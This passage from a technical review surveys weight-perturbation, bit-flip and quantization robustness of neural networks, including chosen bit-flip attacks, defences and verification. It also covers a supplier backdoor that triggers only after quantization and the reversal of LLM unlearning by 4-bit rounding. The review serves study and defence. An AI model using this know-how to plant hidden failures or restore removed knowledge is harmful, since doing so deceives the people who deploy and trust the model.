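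Tsai and colleagues also tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs. At a weight budget of 0.001, the standard version's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 13.1%, while that of the version that did best at that budget fell only from 42.7% to 38.7%. With unperturbed weights, however, this version was 16 percentage points less accurate than the standard one. They didn't repeat the experiments in the companion paper with different random seeds, so it is hard to say how much of any small difference is due to chance.

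### Why robustness to one change need not bring the other

There is a good reason to expect some robustness to carry over from weights to inputs. An input change shifts the weighted sums in a layer, and a suitable change to the layer's weights can shift them by exactly the same amounts. To find it, divide each unit's shift equally among its weights, then match the sign of each change to the sign of its input. The largest weight change needed is at most

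ε_w = ε_x × R / S,

where R is the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit and S is the sum of the absolute inputs. In the first layer of the small example, R = 1 and S = 2, so a weight change of at most 0.05 can reproduce any input change of up to 0.1. If the network classified an image correctly under every weight change of that size, it would also do so under every such input change.

An ordinary weight test applies the same weight change to every image, but reproducing an input attack takes a different weight change for each one. A network can therefore pass the test, with high average accuracy under the worst shared weight change, and still misclassify most images when an attacker tailors an input change to each.

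There is less reason to expect robustness to input changes to carry over to weight changes. A weight change can shift each unit independently, in any layer, and there may be no small input change that has the same effect. Adversarial training covers only the combinations of shifts that input changes can produce. This would explain why adversarial training didn't make Tsai and colleagues' network more robust to weight changes, but not why it made the network less robust to them.

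Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) studied the link from weights to inputs more formally in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They concluded that flatness, meaning that the loss curves only gently as the weights change, implies robustness to small changes to a given example but not to larger ones. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, so flatness around a correctly classified image doesn't rule out a region of wrong answers a little further away.

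Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that even their guarantee for small changes has a gap. The guarantee uses the curvature of the loss and ignores its slope, assuming that the slope is zero once training has reached a minimum. But only the average slope over the training set has to be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. The slopes for the three examples cancel, but none is zero. Changing x to 0.99 raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by 0.00232, over 210 times the increase the formula allows.

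Opazo corrected the formula, which covers changes to the values entering the last layer, by putting the slope back, and tested it on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The bound was typically 4% above the actual increase in loss when the change was a hundred-thousandth of the length of the vector of those values, but typically 38 times too high when the change was 1% of that length. Bounds through a whole network can become looser at each layer, so they are unlikely to give useful guarantees for large networks unless the changes are very small.

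### Evidence from larger networks

Later experiments on larger networks support Tsai and colleagues' conclusion that training against weight changes is a weak substitute for training against input attacks, though the benefit can be more than slight. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) trained networks against weight changes with SAM and then attacked only the inputs. The table shows accuracy for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard collection, and change each image by a total length of at most 32/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

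| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5 | 31.7 |
| Weight changes only (SAM) | 94.7 | 51.8 |
| Input changes only | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| Input and weight changes | 89.7 | 86.3 |

SAM raised accuracy under attack by 20 percentage points without lowering ordinary accuracy, but left it 33 points below adversarial training. The attacks were also mild, since the adversarially trained network in the table had trained on image changes four times as large. SAM's benefit also varied with the architecture. In a separate comparison, it was 11.9 points for this network, 2.4 for a wider ResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer.

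The success of SAM also weakens a conclusion in the companion paper. Tsai and colleagues trained directly on worst-case weight changes, got accuracies of only 10% to 14%, and concluded that the direct approach is ineffective. Their worst-case changes could be as large as 0.01 per weight, which is enough to reduce a standard network to chance accuracy. SAM takes a single, usually much smaller step, so the direct approach probably failed in their tests because the changes were too large.

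For text, it is less clear whether perturbing weights or inputs during training works better. Zhang and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. SAM lowered the success rate of one word-changing attack from 22.7% to 17.1%, and that of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. Training on examples from the first attack lowered its success rate to 16.9% but raised that of the second to 86.8%.

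The best evidence for a close link between the two kinds of robustness comes from *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021), which compared many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For each network, they measured the loss on adversarial images, then changed the weights, recomputed the adversarial images for the altered network, and measured how much the loss rose. Networks with a lower loss on adversarial images also had a smaller rise under random weight changes, with a correlation of 0.85. For worst-case weight changes, the correlation was only 0.54.

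This correlation doesn't contradict the finding that adversarial training can reduce tolerance to weight changes. Stutz and colleagues used some kind of adversarial training on every network, so the correlation can't show how those networks would compare with standard ones. The correlation also concerns the loss on adversarial images. Stutz and colleagues say that tolerance to weight changes on unaltered images can't be expected to go with robustness to input attacks.

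Overfitting may explain part of the correlation. Late in adversarial training, a network's loss on new adversarial images starts to rise while its loss on the training images keeps falling. Tolerance to weight changes worsened at the same time, and stopping training early improved both this tolerance and the loss on new adversarial images. How much a network has overfitted could therefore affect both measurements, even if tolerance to weight changes doesn't itself protect against input attacks.

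Their worst-case test searches for the input and weight changes together, so it is the closest counterpart on a larger network to the joint test on MNIST. The table gives results for three of the ResNet-18 networks. Error is the share of test images misclassified under input attack alone. The last two columns show how much the loss on adversarial images rose when the weights changed too. In each layer, random changes could be up to 50% of the length of the weights, and worst-case changes up to 0.075%.

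| Training | Error under input attack (%) | Rise in loss, random weights | Rise in loss, worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 62.8 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Adversarial images and weight changes | 54.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Adversarial images with AutoAugment | 54.0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

For all three networks, the worst-case change did more damage than the random one, although its limit was over 600 times smaller. Adding weight changes to adversarial training improved all three measurements, in line with the MNIST result. But AutoAugment, which only adds variety to the training images, did about as well against input attacks and better against worst-case weight changes. Training on weight changes is therefore not the only way to gain both kinds of robustness, and it may not be the best.

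### No fixed exchange rate between the budgets

Anyone who combines the two tests into one score has to decide how large a weight budget to set against a given pixel budget. Zhang and colleagues derived a rate for a simple linear classifier. In their model, one input feature is hard for an attacker to alter, and many others are only weakly related to the label, with an average strength of η. Training against input changes and training against weight changes both make the classifier rely more on the first feature. For small budgets, they do so to the same degree when

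2 + 3/ε_w² ≈ 2η/ε_x.

If η is 0.1, an input budget of 0.001 corresponds to a weight budget of about 0.12, and an input budget of 0.01 to about 0.41. Increasing the input budget tenfold thus increases the matching weight budget about 3.3 times, and the rate also depends on η, a property of the data. This calculation matches the effects of training. In the earlier calculation, the two budgets rise in proportion because the weight change only has to reproduce the effect of the input change on a single layer's output.

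The choice of budgets can decide which network gets the better joint score. Suppose network P keeps 90% accuracy up to a pixel budget of 0.2 and a weight budget of 0.005, while network Q keeps 90% up to a pixel budget of 0.05 and a weight budget of 0.02. Each network falls to 10% beyond either of its limits. On a grid with pixel budgets up to 0.2 and weight budgets up to 0.01, P averages 50% and Q 30%. On a grid with pixel budgets up to 0.05 and weight budgets up to 0.02, P averages 30% and Q 90%.

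## Random and chosen bit flips in 8-bit image classifiers

Those experiments limited how far each weight could move. When the limit is instead on the number of flipped bits, the damage depends heavily on which bits flip, as Rakin, He and Fan showed in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019). In an 8-bit ResNet-18, 100 random flips lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, while 13 chosen flips lowered it to the level of random guessing. The networks they tested are now outdated, but the result still explains why tolerance of accidental faults isn't evidence of security. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes research on accidental faults and research on deliberate attacks as separate lines of work.

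### Thirteen chosen flips and a hundred random ones

Rakin and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the weights, and they used gradients to choose which bits to flip. They ran each attack five times and counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

| 8-bit network | Bits of weights | Accuracy before (%) | Chosen flips (median) | Share of bits flipped |
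|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 488,806,720 | 56.13 | 17 | 1 in 28.8 million |
| ResNet-18 | 93,516,096 | 69.50 | 13 | 1 in 7.2 million |
| ResNet-34 | 174,381,376 | 73.13 | 11 | 1 in 15.9 million |
| ResNet-50 | 204,456,256 | 75.84 | 11 | 1 in 18.6 million |

(The paper's abstract gives ResNet-18 a starting accuracy of 69.8%, but that figure belongs to the full-precision version.)

The random flips must have done so little because nearly all of them landed on weights that hardly mattered. The size of the changes can't explain it. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it more than flipping any other bit. One bit in eight is a top bit, so 100 random flips include 12 or 13 of these largest changes on average, which is about as many as all the flips in the attack. A full-precision ResNet-18 was much more fragile, and failed after one flip in the highest exponent bit of a randomly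 picked weight.

Yao, Rakin and Fan repeated the comparison in *DeepHammer* (2020) on a much smaller network, an 8-bit ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Again, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while 21 chosen flips lowered it from 90.70% to 10.92%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They also found that a single random flip made no observable difference 99% of the time. At that rate, about one of the 100 random flips would have a visible effect, which fits the small loss they measured.

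Those 21 flips are about one bit in 100,000, a far larger share than in ResNet-18. Yao and colleagues needed between 2 and 24 flips across the 12 combinations of network and dataset they tried, although the networks ranged from 270,000 weights to 138 million. The share of bits flipped is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is. When they allowed only bits that they could physically flip in their test machine, the number needed for ResNet-20 rose only from 20 to 21.

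An input attack can drive accuracy to zero, but neither of these attacks did, because the same altered weights apply to every image. Yao and colleagues found that their damaged networks gave almost every image the same label. On a test set with equally many images per class, a network that always gives the same label is right for only one class, so its accuracy equals that of random guessing. An accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet is therefore a complete failure, no milder than 0% under an input attack.

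Chosen flips also did more damage in early layers, at least in one network. Rakin and colleagues found that 20 chosen flips in the first layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 reduced its accuracy to 10.06%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%. Cheney and colleagues found the same pattern with random damage. Rakin and colleagues attribute the difference to errors growing from layer to layer, but add that this explanation may be too simple, because in ResNets the chosen bits were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

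Early defences helped little. Rakin and colleagues trained a network with one chosen bit flipped in each batch, but it became no harder to attack. They argued that among 93 million bits there will always be others that are vulnerable. Yao and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by marking the most damaging bits as protected and searching again. After ten rounds, the attack was hardly any weaker. Doubling the width of ResNet-20 helped slightly, with accuracy at 14.19% after 30 flips.

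### Making a network tolerate random bit errors

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. Running memory at a lower voltage saves energy but flips bits at random. They estimated that a network able to tolerate errors in 1% of its bits would cut the energy used by on-chip memory by roughly 30%. Common error-correcting codes can't cope with that rate, because 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more errors, so they changed the network instead, in three steps. Most of their tests used a convolutional network with 5.5 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. At 8 bits per weight, an error rate of 1% means about 440,000 flips.

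They began with how the weights are converted to integers. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified, averaged over 50 random draws of the bit errors.

| Quantization scheme | No bit errors | 0.05% of bits flipped | 0.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for the whole network | 4.63 | 86.01 | 90.71 |
| One scale per layer | 4.36 | 5.51 | 24.76 |
| Range fitted to each layer's lowest and highest weight | 4.36 | 6.47 | 40.78 |
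| Fitted range, unsigned integers | 4.42 | 6.97 | 17.00 |
| Fitted range, unsigned integers, rounding to nearest | 4.32 | 5.10 | 11.28 |

The scale matters because flipping the top bit moves a weight by half the range that the integers cover. If one layer has large weights and the whole network shares a scale, a flip in any other layer can cause a change many times larger than that layer's weights. Giving each layer its own scale removes most of this damage. With signed integers, fitting the range more tightly made results worse at the higher rate, although a tighter range should help. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the top bit no longer matching the weight's sign when the range isn't centred on zero. Unsigned integers avoid the problem. Rounding to the nearest integer, instead of cutting off the fraction, also helped. They suggest that a network can learn to compensate for cut-off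 fractions during training, but that bit errors later magnify the inaccuracy.

Without bit errors, the five schemes differ in accuracy by at most 0.31 percentage points, so this accuracy alone would be no reason to prefer the last to the first.

The next step was weight clipping, which keeps every weight between −c and c throughout training. Clipping works because training also favors confident predictions, which require large differences between scores. A network that can't use large weights has to build those differences from many small ones. Shrinking all the weights would not by itself make the network more robust, because the errors caused by bit flips and the scores they disturb would shrink together.

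Suppose the weights in a layer range from −1 to 1, and one unit has 100 inputs, each equal to 1. The unit could reach a score of 10 with ten weights of 1 and ninety of 0. Flipping the top bit of any weight, even one at 0, then changes the score by about 1, or 10%. If clipping limits the weights to between −0.1 and 0.1, the unit needs all 100 weights at 0.1 to reach the same score, and a top-bit flip changes it by only about 0.1, or 1%.

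Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by making the network less confident. They set the training target for the correct class at 0.9 instead of 1, so the network needed smaller differences between scores. If confidence forces the network to spread its weights, clipping should then protect it less. With 1% of bits flipped, lowering the target raised a clipped network's error from 13.08% to 29.40%, which strongly supports their explanation. *The Weight of a Bit* reports a related finding from earlier work, that pruned 8-bit networks are more sensitive to bit flips, presumably because they have less redundancy.

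The last step was to train with random bit errors. At each update, the training program computes the loss once with the correct weights and once with freshly flipped bits, then uses both results to adjust the correct weights. This favours weights that still give the right answer when some of their bits are flipped. The table shows how the classification error fell as Stutz and colleagues added clipping, with a separate limit for each layer, and then training with a bit error rate of 1%.

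| 8-bit network | No bit errors | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| With clipping | 4.96 | 6.21 | 7.04 | 8.14 |
| With clipping and random-error training | 4.62 | 5.62 | 6.36 | 7.02 |

Clipping produced most of the gain in robustness. Random-error training added less, but it also recovered some of the accuracy lost to clipping. It was less effective without clipping because some weights grew larger in response to the errors.

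The bit errors used in training have to be new each time. Stutz and colleagues also trained a network on one fixed pattern that flipped 2.5% of its bits. The network misclassified 7.87% of images under that pattern, but 14.14% when only 1% of the bits were flipped, all from the same pattern, because it had learned to rely on the errors it was trained with. Networks trained on random errors were much more accurate under error patterns measured on real chips, including one whose errors lined up in columns.

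### The same defences against chosen flips

Stutz and colleagues then tested their networks against an attacker who knew the weights and could flip up to 640 bits, at most one per weight. They ran the attack 80 times with different settings and reported the worst result. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images misclassified; random guessing would misclassify 90%.

| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
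|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 4.89 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 91.18 |
| With clipping | 5.34 | 20.48 | 60.76 | 79.12 | 83.93 |
| With clipping and random errors | 5.42 | 14.66 | 33.86 | 54.24 | 80.36 |
| With clipping and chosen errors | 5.54 | 15.20 | 26.22 | 55.06 | 77.43 |

With robust quantization alone, 160 chosen bit flips destroyed the network's accuracy, while about 22,000 random flips (a rate of 0.05%) raised its error by less than one percentage point. Clipping and training gave meaningful protection against a few hundred chosen flips, but most of that protection was gone at 640 flips.

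Training on random errors worked about as well as training on chosen ones, which is surprising because random pixel noise gave Goodfellow and colleagues' network almost no protection against attack. But that noise was only as large as the attack's changes. Stutz and colleagues trained this network with 2% of its bits flipped, which is about 880,000 flips at each step and over a thousand times the attacker's largest budget. The large number of flips probably compensates for their being random.

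Stutz and colleagues' results also qualify Rakin and colleagues' conclusion that training on chosen flips doesn't help. Rakin and colleagues used one flip per batch and no clipping, while Stutz and colleagues used 160 flips on CIFAR-10. The benefit was clearer on MNIST digits, where training on chosen rather than random flips reduced the error rate under 240 flips from 81.16% to 41.66%.

The protection didn't extend to TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where all the defended networks misclassified over 96% of images after 240 flips. It also depended on the type of normalization. Stutz and colleagues mostly used group normalization, which rescales the values inside the network separately for each image. When they instead used batch normalization, which relies on averages recorded during training, a clipped network misclassified 89.48% of images after 160 flips chosen by Rakin and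 colleagues' method, compared with 14.84% for the group-normalized version. Rakin and colleagues' own networks used batch normalization, which may explain part of their fragility.

The measured error also depends on how well the attacker searches for harmful flips. With Rakin and colleagues' method, 320 flips raised the clipped network's error to 24.96%, but Stutz and colleagues' stronger search raised it to 60.76%. A better search might find worse flips, so the figures in the table are lower limits on the error an attacker could cause.

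More recent defences repair the weights instead of training the network to tolerate errors. *SANAI* adds error-correcting check bits for the most sensitive layers and hides them in the lowest bits of less sensitive ones, so they need no extra memory. A secret key scatters neighbouring weights across groups of check bits, which makes it hard for an attacker to overload any one group. After 500 chosen flips, an 8-bit ResNet-18 was 10.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the repair restored its accuracy to 94.9%. The method also kept accuracy within about one percentage point of normal at random error rates of up to 12%.

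These results assume that errors occur only in the protected layers and not in the check bits. In the stronger of the two codes, each group has 48 protected bits and 88 check bits, and the code can repair up to 12 errors. At an error rate of 12%, the protected bits contain about 6 errors on average. If the check bits had the same error rate, the group would contain about 16 errors, more than the code can repair. The 12% figure therefore doesn't show that the method tolerates that error rate when errors are spread evenly over the whole memory.

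### What verification can prove

Formal verification covers every permitted change, so its result doesn't depend on how well a search finds harmful ones. BFAVerifier, a 2025 program by Zhang and colleagues, tries to prove that flipping up to a given number of bits in any one weight or bias can't change a network's answer. The proof can cover a single input or a region around it, so it can guarantee robustness to an input change and a weight change together.

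Checking every possible flip separately would take too long. A network with 129,900 parameters of 8 bits each has about 21 million altered versions if an attacker may flip up to four bits in one parameter. BFAVerifier checks many versions at once. For example, flipping one bit of the stored integer 85 gives either −43 or a value from 21 to 117. The program treats the weight as an unknown number between 21 and 117 and calculates how far the scores could move, then does the same for −43. If the correct class keeps the highest score in both cases, the weight is safe. If not, the program splits the range in half and tries again, since bounds on narrower ranges are tighter. Any parameters still unresolved go to an exact solver, which either proves them safe or produces an input and a set of flips that change the answer.

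The largest networks for which Zhang and colleagues checked every parameter this way had three or five hidden layers of 100 units and classified MNIST digits. They set 720 tasks, each combining a network, an image region and a limit of one, two or four flips. BFAVerifier proved the network safe in 612 tasks, found a successful attack in 20 and reached the one-hour time limit in 88. The range calculation alone took about 12 minutes on a graphics processor for a single image and about 34 minutes for a region around it.

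For networks of up to 6 million parameters, the checks covered only a sample from each layer. On the 8-bit digit networks, these partial checks took 14.8 hours of processor time, compared with 488.2 hours for analysing each altered version separately. The exact solver is harder to scale, because the problem it solves is NP-complete even when only one parameter can change. It is also exact only for networks with ReLU or similar activation functions.

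Verification also found weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tested small networks trained to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, using 55 pairs of a network and a safety property that held when no bits were flipped. Allowing up to four flips in one parameter, the program found flips that broke the property in 133 of the 165 tasks, proved the property held in 14 and ran out of time in 18. For every property tested, at least 98% of the parameters were safe on average, but an attack needs only one unsafe parameter. Engineers could therefore use the program's list of parameters it can't prove safe to decide which ones to protect.

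A proof of this kind wouldn't rule out the attack on ResNet-18, which spread its flips over several weights. ResNet-18 is also about 90 times as large as the largest network that Zhang and colleagues checked in full. Even in that network, allowing changes to two parameters instead of one would mean considering about 8.4 billion pairs. Zhang and colleagues' method for ranges can handle several unknown parameters at once, but they had not found an efficient way to group the pairs.

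## How quantization itself affects robustness

Quantizing a network rounds its weights, which changes nearly all of them by a small amount, whereas bit flips change a few weights by a large amount. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, treat rounding as a deterministic perturbation, unlike random weight noise, because the same weights always get the same errors. Rounding normally also differs from an attack, since nobody picks the errors to do harm. At 8 bits a network usually keeps its accuracy, but its robustness can improve or worsen depending on the test.

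### The size of the rounding error

When each weight has N bits, the step between neighbouring stored values is

step = largest absolute weight / (2^(N−1) − 1).

The largest rounding error is again half a step. The table shows the weight 0.85, from the earlier group whose largest weight is 1.27, rounded at four different bit widths.

| Bits | Step | Largest rounding error | 0.85 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
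| 8 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.850 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.860 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.091 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 1.270 | 0.635 | 1.270 |

Removing one bit roughly doubles the error. At 2 bits, every weight between −0.635 and 0.635 becomes zero. The typical error is smaller than the largest error, and is about 0.29 of a step if the weights are spread evenly between the stored values. The errors in a unit's many weights also tend to cancel out, as random noise does.

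### Using certified bounds to choose the rounded weights

A certified bound is a size of weight change that provably can't alter the network's answer. Suppose the values entering the last layer add up to 2.5 and the correct class leads by 1.5. The last-layer bound given earlier then guarantees that the answer stays the same if every weight in that layer moves by less than 0.3. If the layer's largest weight is 1, 3-bit rounding moves each weight by at most 0.17, so the guarantee holds. With 2-bit rounding, a weight can move by as much as 0.5, so the guarantee no longer applies.

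Weng, Zhao and colleagues calculated such bounds for deeper networks in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* and used them to guide quantization. They enclosed each ReLU between two straight lines, which gave upper and lower limits on every score, and then searched for the largest weight change at which the correct class was still guaranteed the highest score. They repeated this for 100 training images and usually took the median bound for each layer. To quantize the network, they then looked for rounded weights that kept the training error low without moving any weight further than that bound.

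On photographs of house numbers, the limits raised the accuracy of a quantized eight-layer network by around 10 percentage points, almost to the level of the unquantized network. The program only finds a good solution near where it starts, and the limits led it to better ones, even though an extra restriction can't improve the best possible solution. The exact limit mattered little until it became far too loose. In a six-layer network at 6 bits, accuracy was 83% when the limit was the largest of the 100 bounds and 76.1% when it was ten times as large.

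I would be wrong to read these limits as guarantees for the finished network.

The certified bounds shrink quickly with distance from the output. In a ten-layer network for handwritten digits, the bound was 0.0083 in the last layer and 0.000002 in the seventh. Rounding to an 8-bit grid can stay within the seventh layer's bound only if every weight in that layer is below about 0.0005, which is far smaller than usual. The limits probably helped by keeping the rounded weights close to the trained ones. Weng and colleagues ran these tests only on small, fully connected networks.

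### How the test changes the ranking of bit widths

In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of bit widths for image classifiers. They quantized four ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, RegNetX-600M and MobileNetV2) with three methods (DoReFa, PACT and LSQ) at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. All three methods round both the weights and the activations (the values passed between layers) while retraining the network. Of the 48 combinations, 12 failed to train, including all but three of those at 2 bits.

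The input attacks included PGD, which follows the gradient in many small steps, and the stronger AutoAttack. Xiao and colleagues also tested 15 types of natural corruption, such as blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. System noise came from small differences in how software decodes or resizes images. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 quantized with LSQ. Under "Any attack", an image counts as correct only if no attack fooled the network.

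| Test | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 66.0 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| PGD, small changes | 33.0 | 21.3 | 17.5 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Any attack, small changes | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Natural corruptions | 26.4 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| System noise | 63.5 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 70.3 |

The 2-bit network did best under attack but worst on every other test. It lost 60% of its accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 54% for the full-precision network, so its lower starting accuracy doesn't fully explain its weakness there. It was also less stable on sequences of gradually changing images, where its answer changed between neighbouring frames 24.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% at full precision.

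Quantization's advantage under attack is limited. The small PGD attack could change each pixel by up to half a brightness level, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. Under the medium and large attacks, accuracy fell almost to zero for every network. Quantization also didn't always help, as the 8-bit DoReFa version of ResNet-18 scored 13.0% under PGD, slightly below the full-precision version.

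The system-noise results are harder to attribute to rounding. Across the 14 kinds of noise, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.53 points at full precision, 1.82 at 8 bits and 2.05 at 2 bits, so most of the increase was already present at 8 bits, the finest rounding. The extra training is a likely cause, because it may have made the quantized networks depend on one way of preparing images. The benchmark has no full-precision network with the same extra training, which would have settled the question.

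### Small pixel changes and patches

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether quantization protects against input attacks. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, found that its effect depends on the strength of the attack. They trained small networks on MNIST digits with weights of 1 to 10 bits and attacked them with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method. Networks with more bits were more accurate when each pixel could change by less than about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, but networks with fewer bits were more accurate under stronger attacks. On a simpler task with two inputs, the advantage switched at 0.125.

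Their explanation is that precise weights let a network draw tighter boundaries between classes. This helps it to separate similar examples but leaves less room around each one. In their geometric model, the average distance from an example to the nearest boundary is about

1 / (2^(q + 1/2) × n^(3/2)),

for q-bit weights and n inputs, so each extra bit halves it. The model gets the direction right but not the size. For 1-bit weights and the 784 pixels of a digit it gives 0.000016, while the crossover on MNIST corresponds to a total change of 0.28.

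*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) also found that quantization gave image classifiers some protection against five attacks. Some of the attacks still succeeded at a high rate, but they had to distort the images more.

A patch attack replaces a small area of the image and can change the pixels there by any amount. In *TriQDef* (ICLR 2026), Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique made 6-by-6-pixel patches using full-precision networks and tested them on quantized versions. The table shows the attack success rate in percent on CIFAR-10 for two ways of making patches, LAVAN and GAP.

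| Patch and network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAN, ResNet-56 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| LAVAN, VGG-16 | 87.2 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| GAP, ResNet-56 | 84.4 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| GAP, VGG-16 | 95.7 | 64.2 | 52.0 | 48.9 |

The LAVAN patches lost little of their effect, even at 2 bits. The GAP patches lost a good deal, mostly between 32 and 8 bits, but still worked about half the time. These results are compatible with quantization protecting against small attacks. When rounding shifts a decision boundary slightly, a change that only just crosses it can fail, but a patch can still work because it can push the image far past the boundary.

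Guesmi and colleagues also compared the full-precision and quantized networks' gradients with respect to the image. The gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05 (1 would mean the same direction). Their edges and textures were much more alike, with a similarity of about 0.8, and Guesmi and colleagues think this shared structure lets patches transfer. But the second measure compares counts that are never negative, so even unrelated gradients would score above zero. The 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated gradients would score.

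Their defence trains one network at several bit widths and penalizes similarity between the versions. It lowered the success rate of unfamiliar patches by over 40% and reduced ordinary accuracy by around 2%. Training on patches alone generalized poorly to patches made at other bit widths.

### When distorted gradients hide a weakness

Some of the protection that quantization seems to give against small attacks may be an illusion, because most attacks follow the gradient and rounding activations distorts it. Suppose a unit rounds its output to the nearest multiple of 0.25. An input of 0.45 gives 0.5, as do inputs slightly above or below it, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Lowering the input to 0.37 would still change the output to 0.25, but the gradient doesn't show this.

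Attackers can find a usable direction for changing a quantized network's weights or inputs by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, though this direction isn't always the best one. They can also use attacks that need no gradient. A network tested with only a single gradient attack may seem highly robust because the attack failed to find the harmful changes.

The RobustMQ results fit this concern. At 2 bits, the LSQ version of ResNet-18 was more accurate than the DoReFa version under PGD (33.0% against 26.6%), but less accurate on the combined score (3.7% against 5.6%), which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Someone testing with PGD alone would have chosen the less robust network. LSQ's lead over the full-precision network also shrank from 19 percentage points under PGD to 2.4 on the combined score, although its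 accuracy was still almost three times as high. Distorted gradients may not be the only reason, because the combined score also includes attacks that limit the total change to an image instead of the change per pixel.

Some of the protection seems to be real. One of the five attacks in the 2024 study uses only the network's answers, not gradients, and it also needed larger distortions on quantized networks. Rounding only the weights doesn't create flat steps, because the weights stay fixed while the input changes. Gorsline and colleagues rounded only weights and biases, so flat steps can't explain the results for their ReLU networks, though the researchers suggest that the gradients may have been misleading in some other way.

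### Behaviour that appears or returns after rounding

Accuracy can also hide changes in behaviour. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a supplier can prepare a model to behave normally at full precision and misbehave once a user quantizes it. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 93.6% on CIFAR-10 both before and after 8-bit quantization, while a prepared one fell from 93.2% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. Random noise of similar size in the weights had no comparable effect. The rounding errors did so much more damage because the supplier had, in effect, chosen how they would perturb the weights.

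Hong and colleagues could also limit the failure to particular images, in which case average accuracy would not reveal it. Retraining the whole model removed the effect, but retraining only its last layer did not. Anyone who quantizes a model from an untrusted source therefore can't rely on tests run before quantization.

Rounding can also unintentionally undo a deliberate change to a model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After 4-bit quantization they retained 83%, while 8-bit quantization made little difference.

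The likely reason is that unlearning changes the weights very little, so most still round to the same values as before. With the 4-bit step of 0.181 from the first table, a change of 0.0001 moves about one weight in 1,800 to a new stored value. With the 8-bit step of 0.01, it moves about one in 100. *QUAIL* (2026) found that over 99.9% of weights in unlearned language models kept the same 4-bit value.

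Zhang and colleagues' scores support this explanation, because rounding reversed the side effects of unlearning along with the forgetting. One unlearning method lowered a model's knowledge score on the news articles it was meant to forget from 63.9 to 27.1, and its score on articles it should have kept from 55.2 to 23.1. After 4-bit rounding, the scores rose to 50.9 and 45.8, close to the original model's 54.4 and 48.2 at 4 bits.

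Overlap may not be the full explanation, since the few weights that change value jump by a whole step. Wang and colleagues add that unlearning often leaves a model in a narrow valley of the loss, where small weight changes in many directions bring the knowledge back. To counter this, they simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With the method above, this reduced the remaining knowledge at 4 bits from 50.9 to 33.0, but it also reduced knowledge that the model should have kept, from 45.8 to 38.9.

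It is still unclear whether this trade-off is unavoidable. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) compared seven methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found none that combined thorough forgetting, high usefulness and resistance to 4-bit quantization. However, *KUDA* (2026) reports a method whose forgetting largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, with some loss of usefulness at 4 bits.

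### Refusals in quantized chat models

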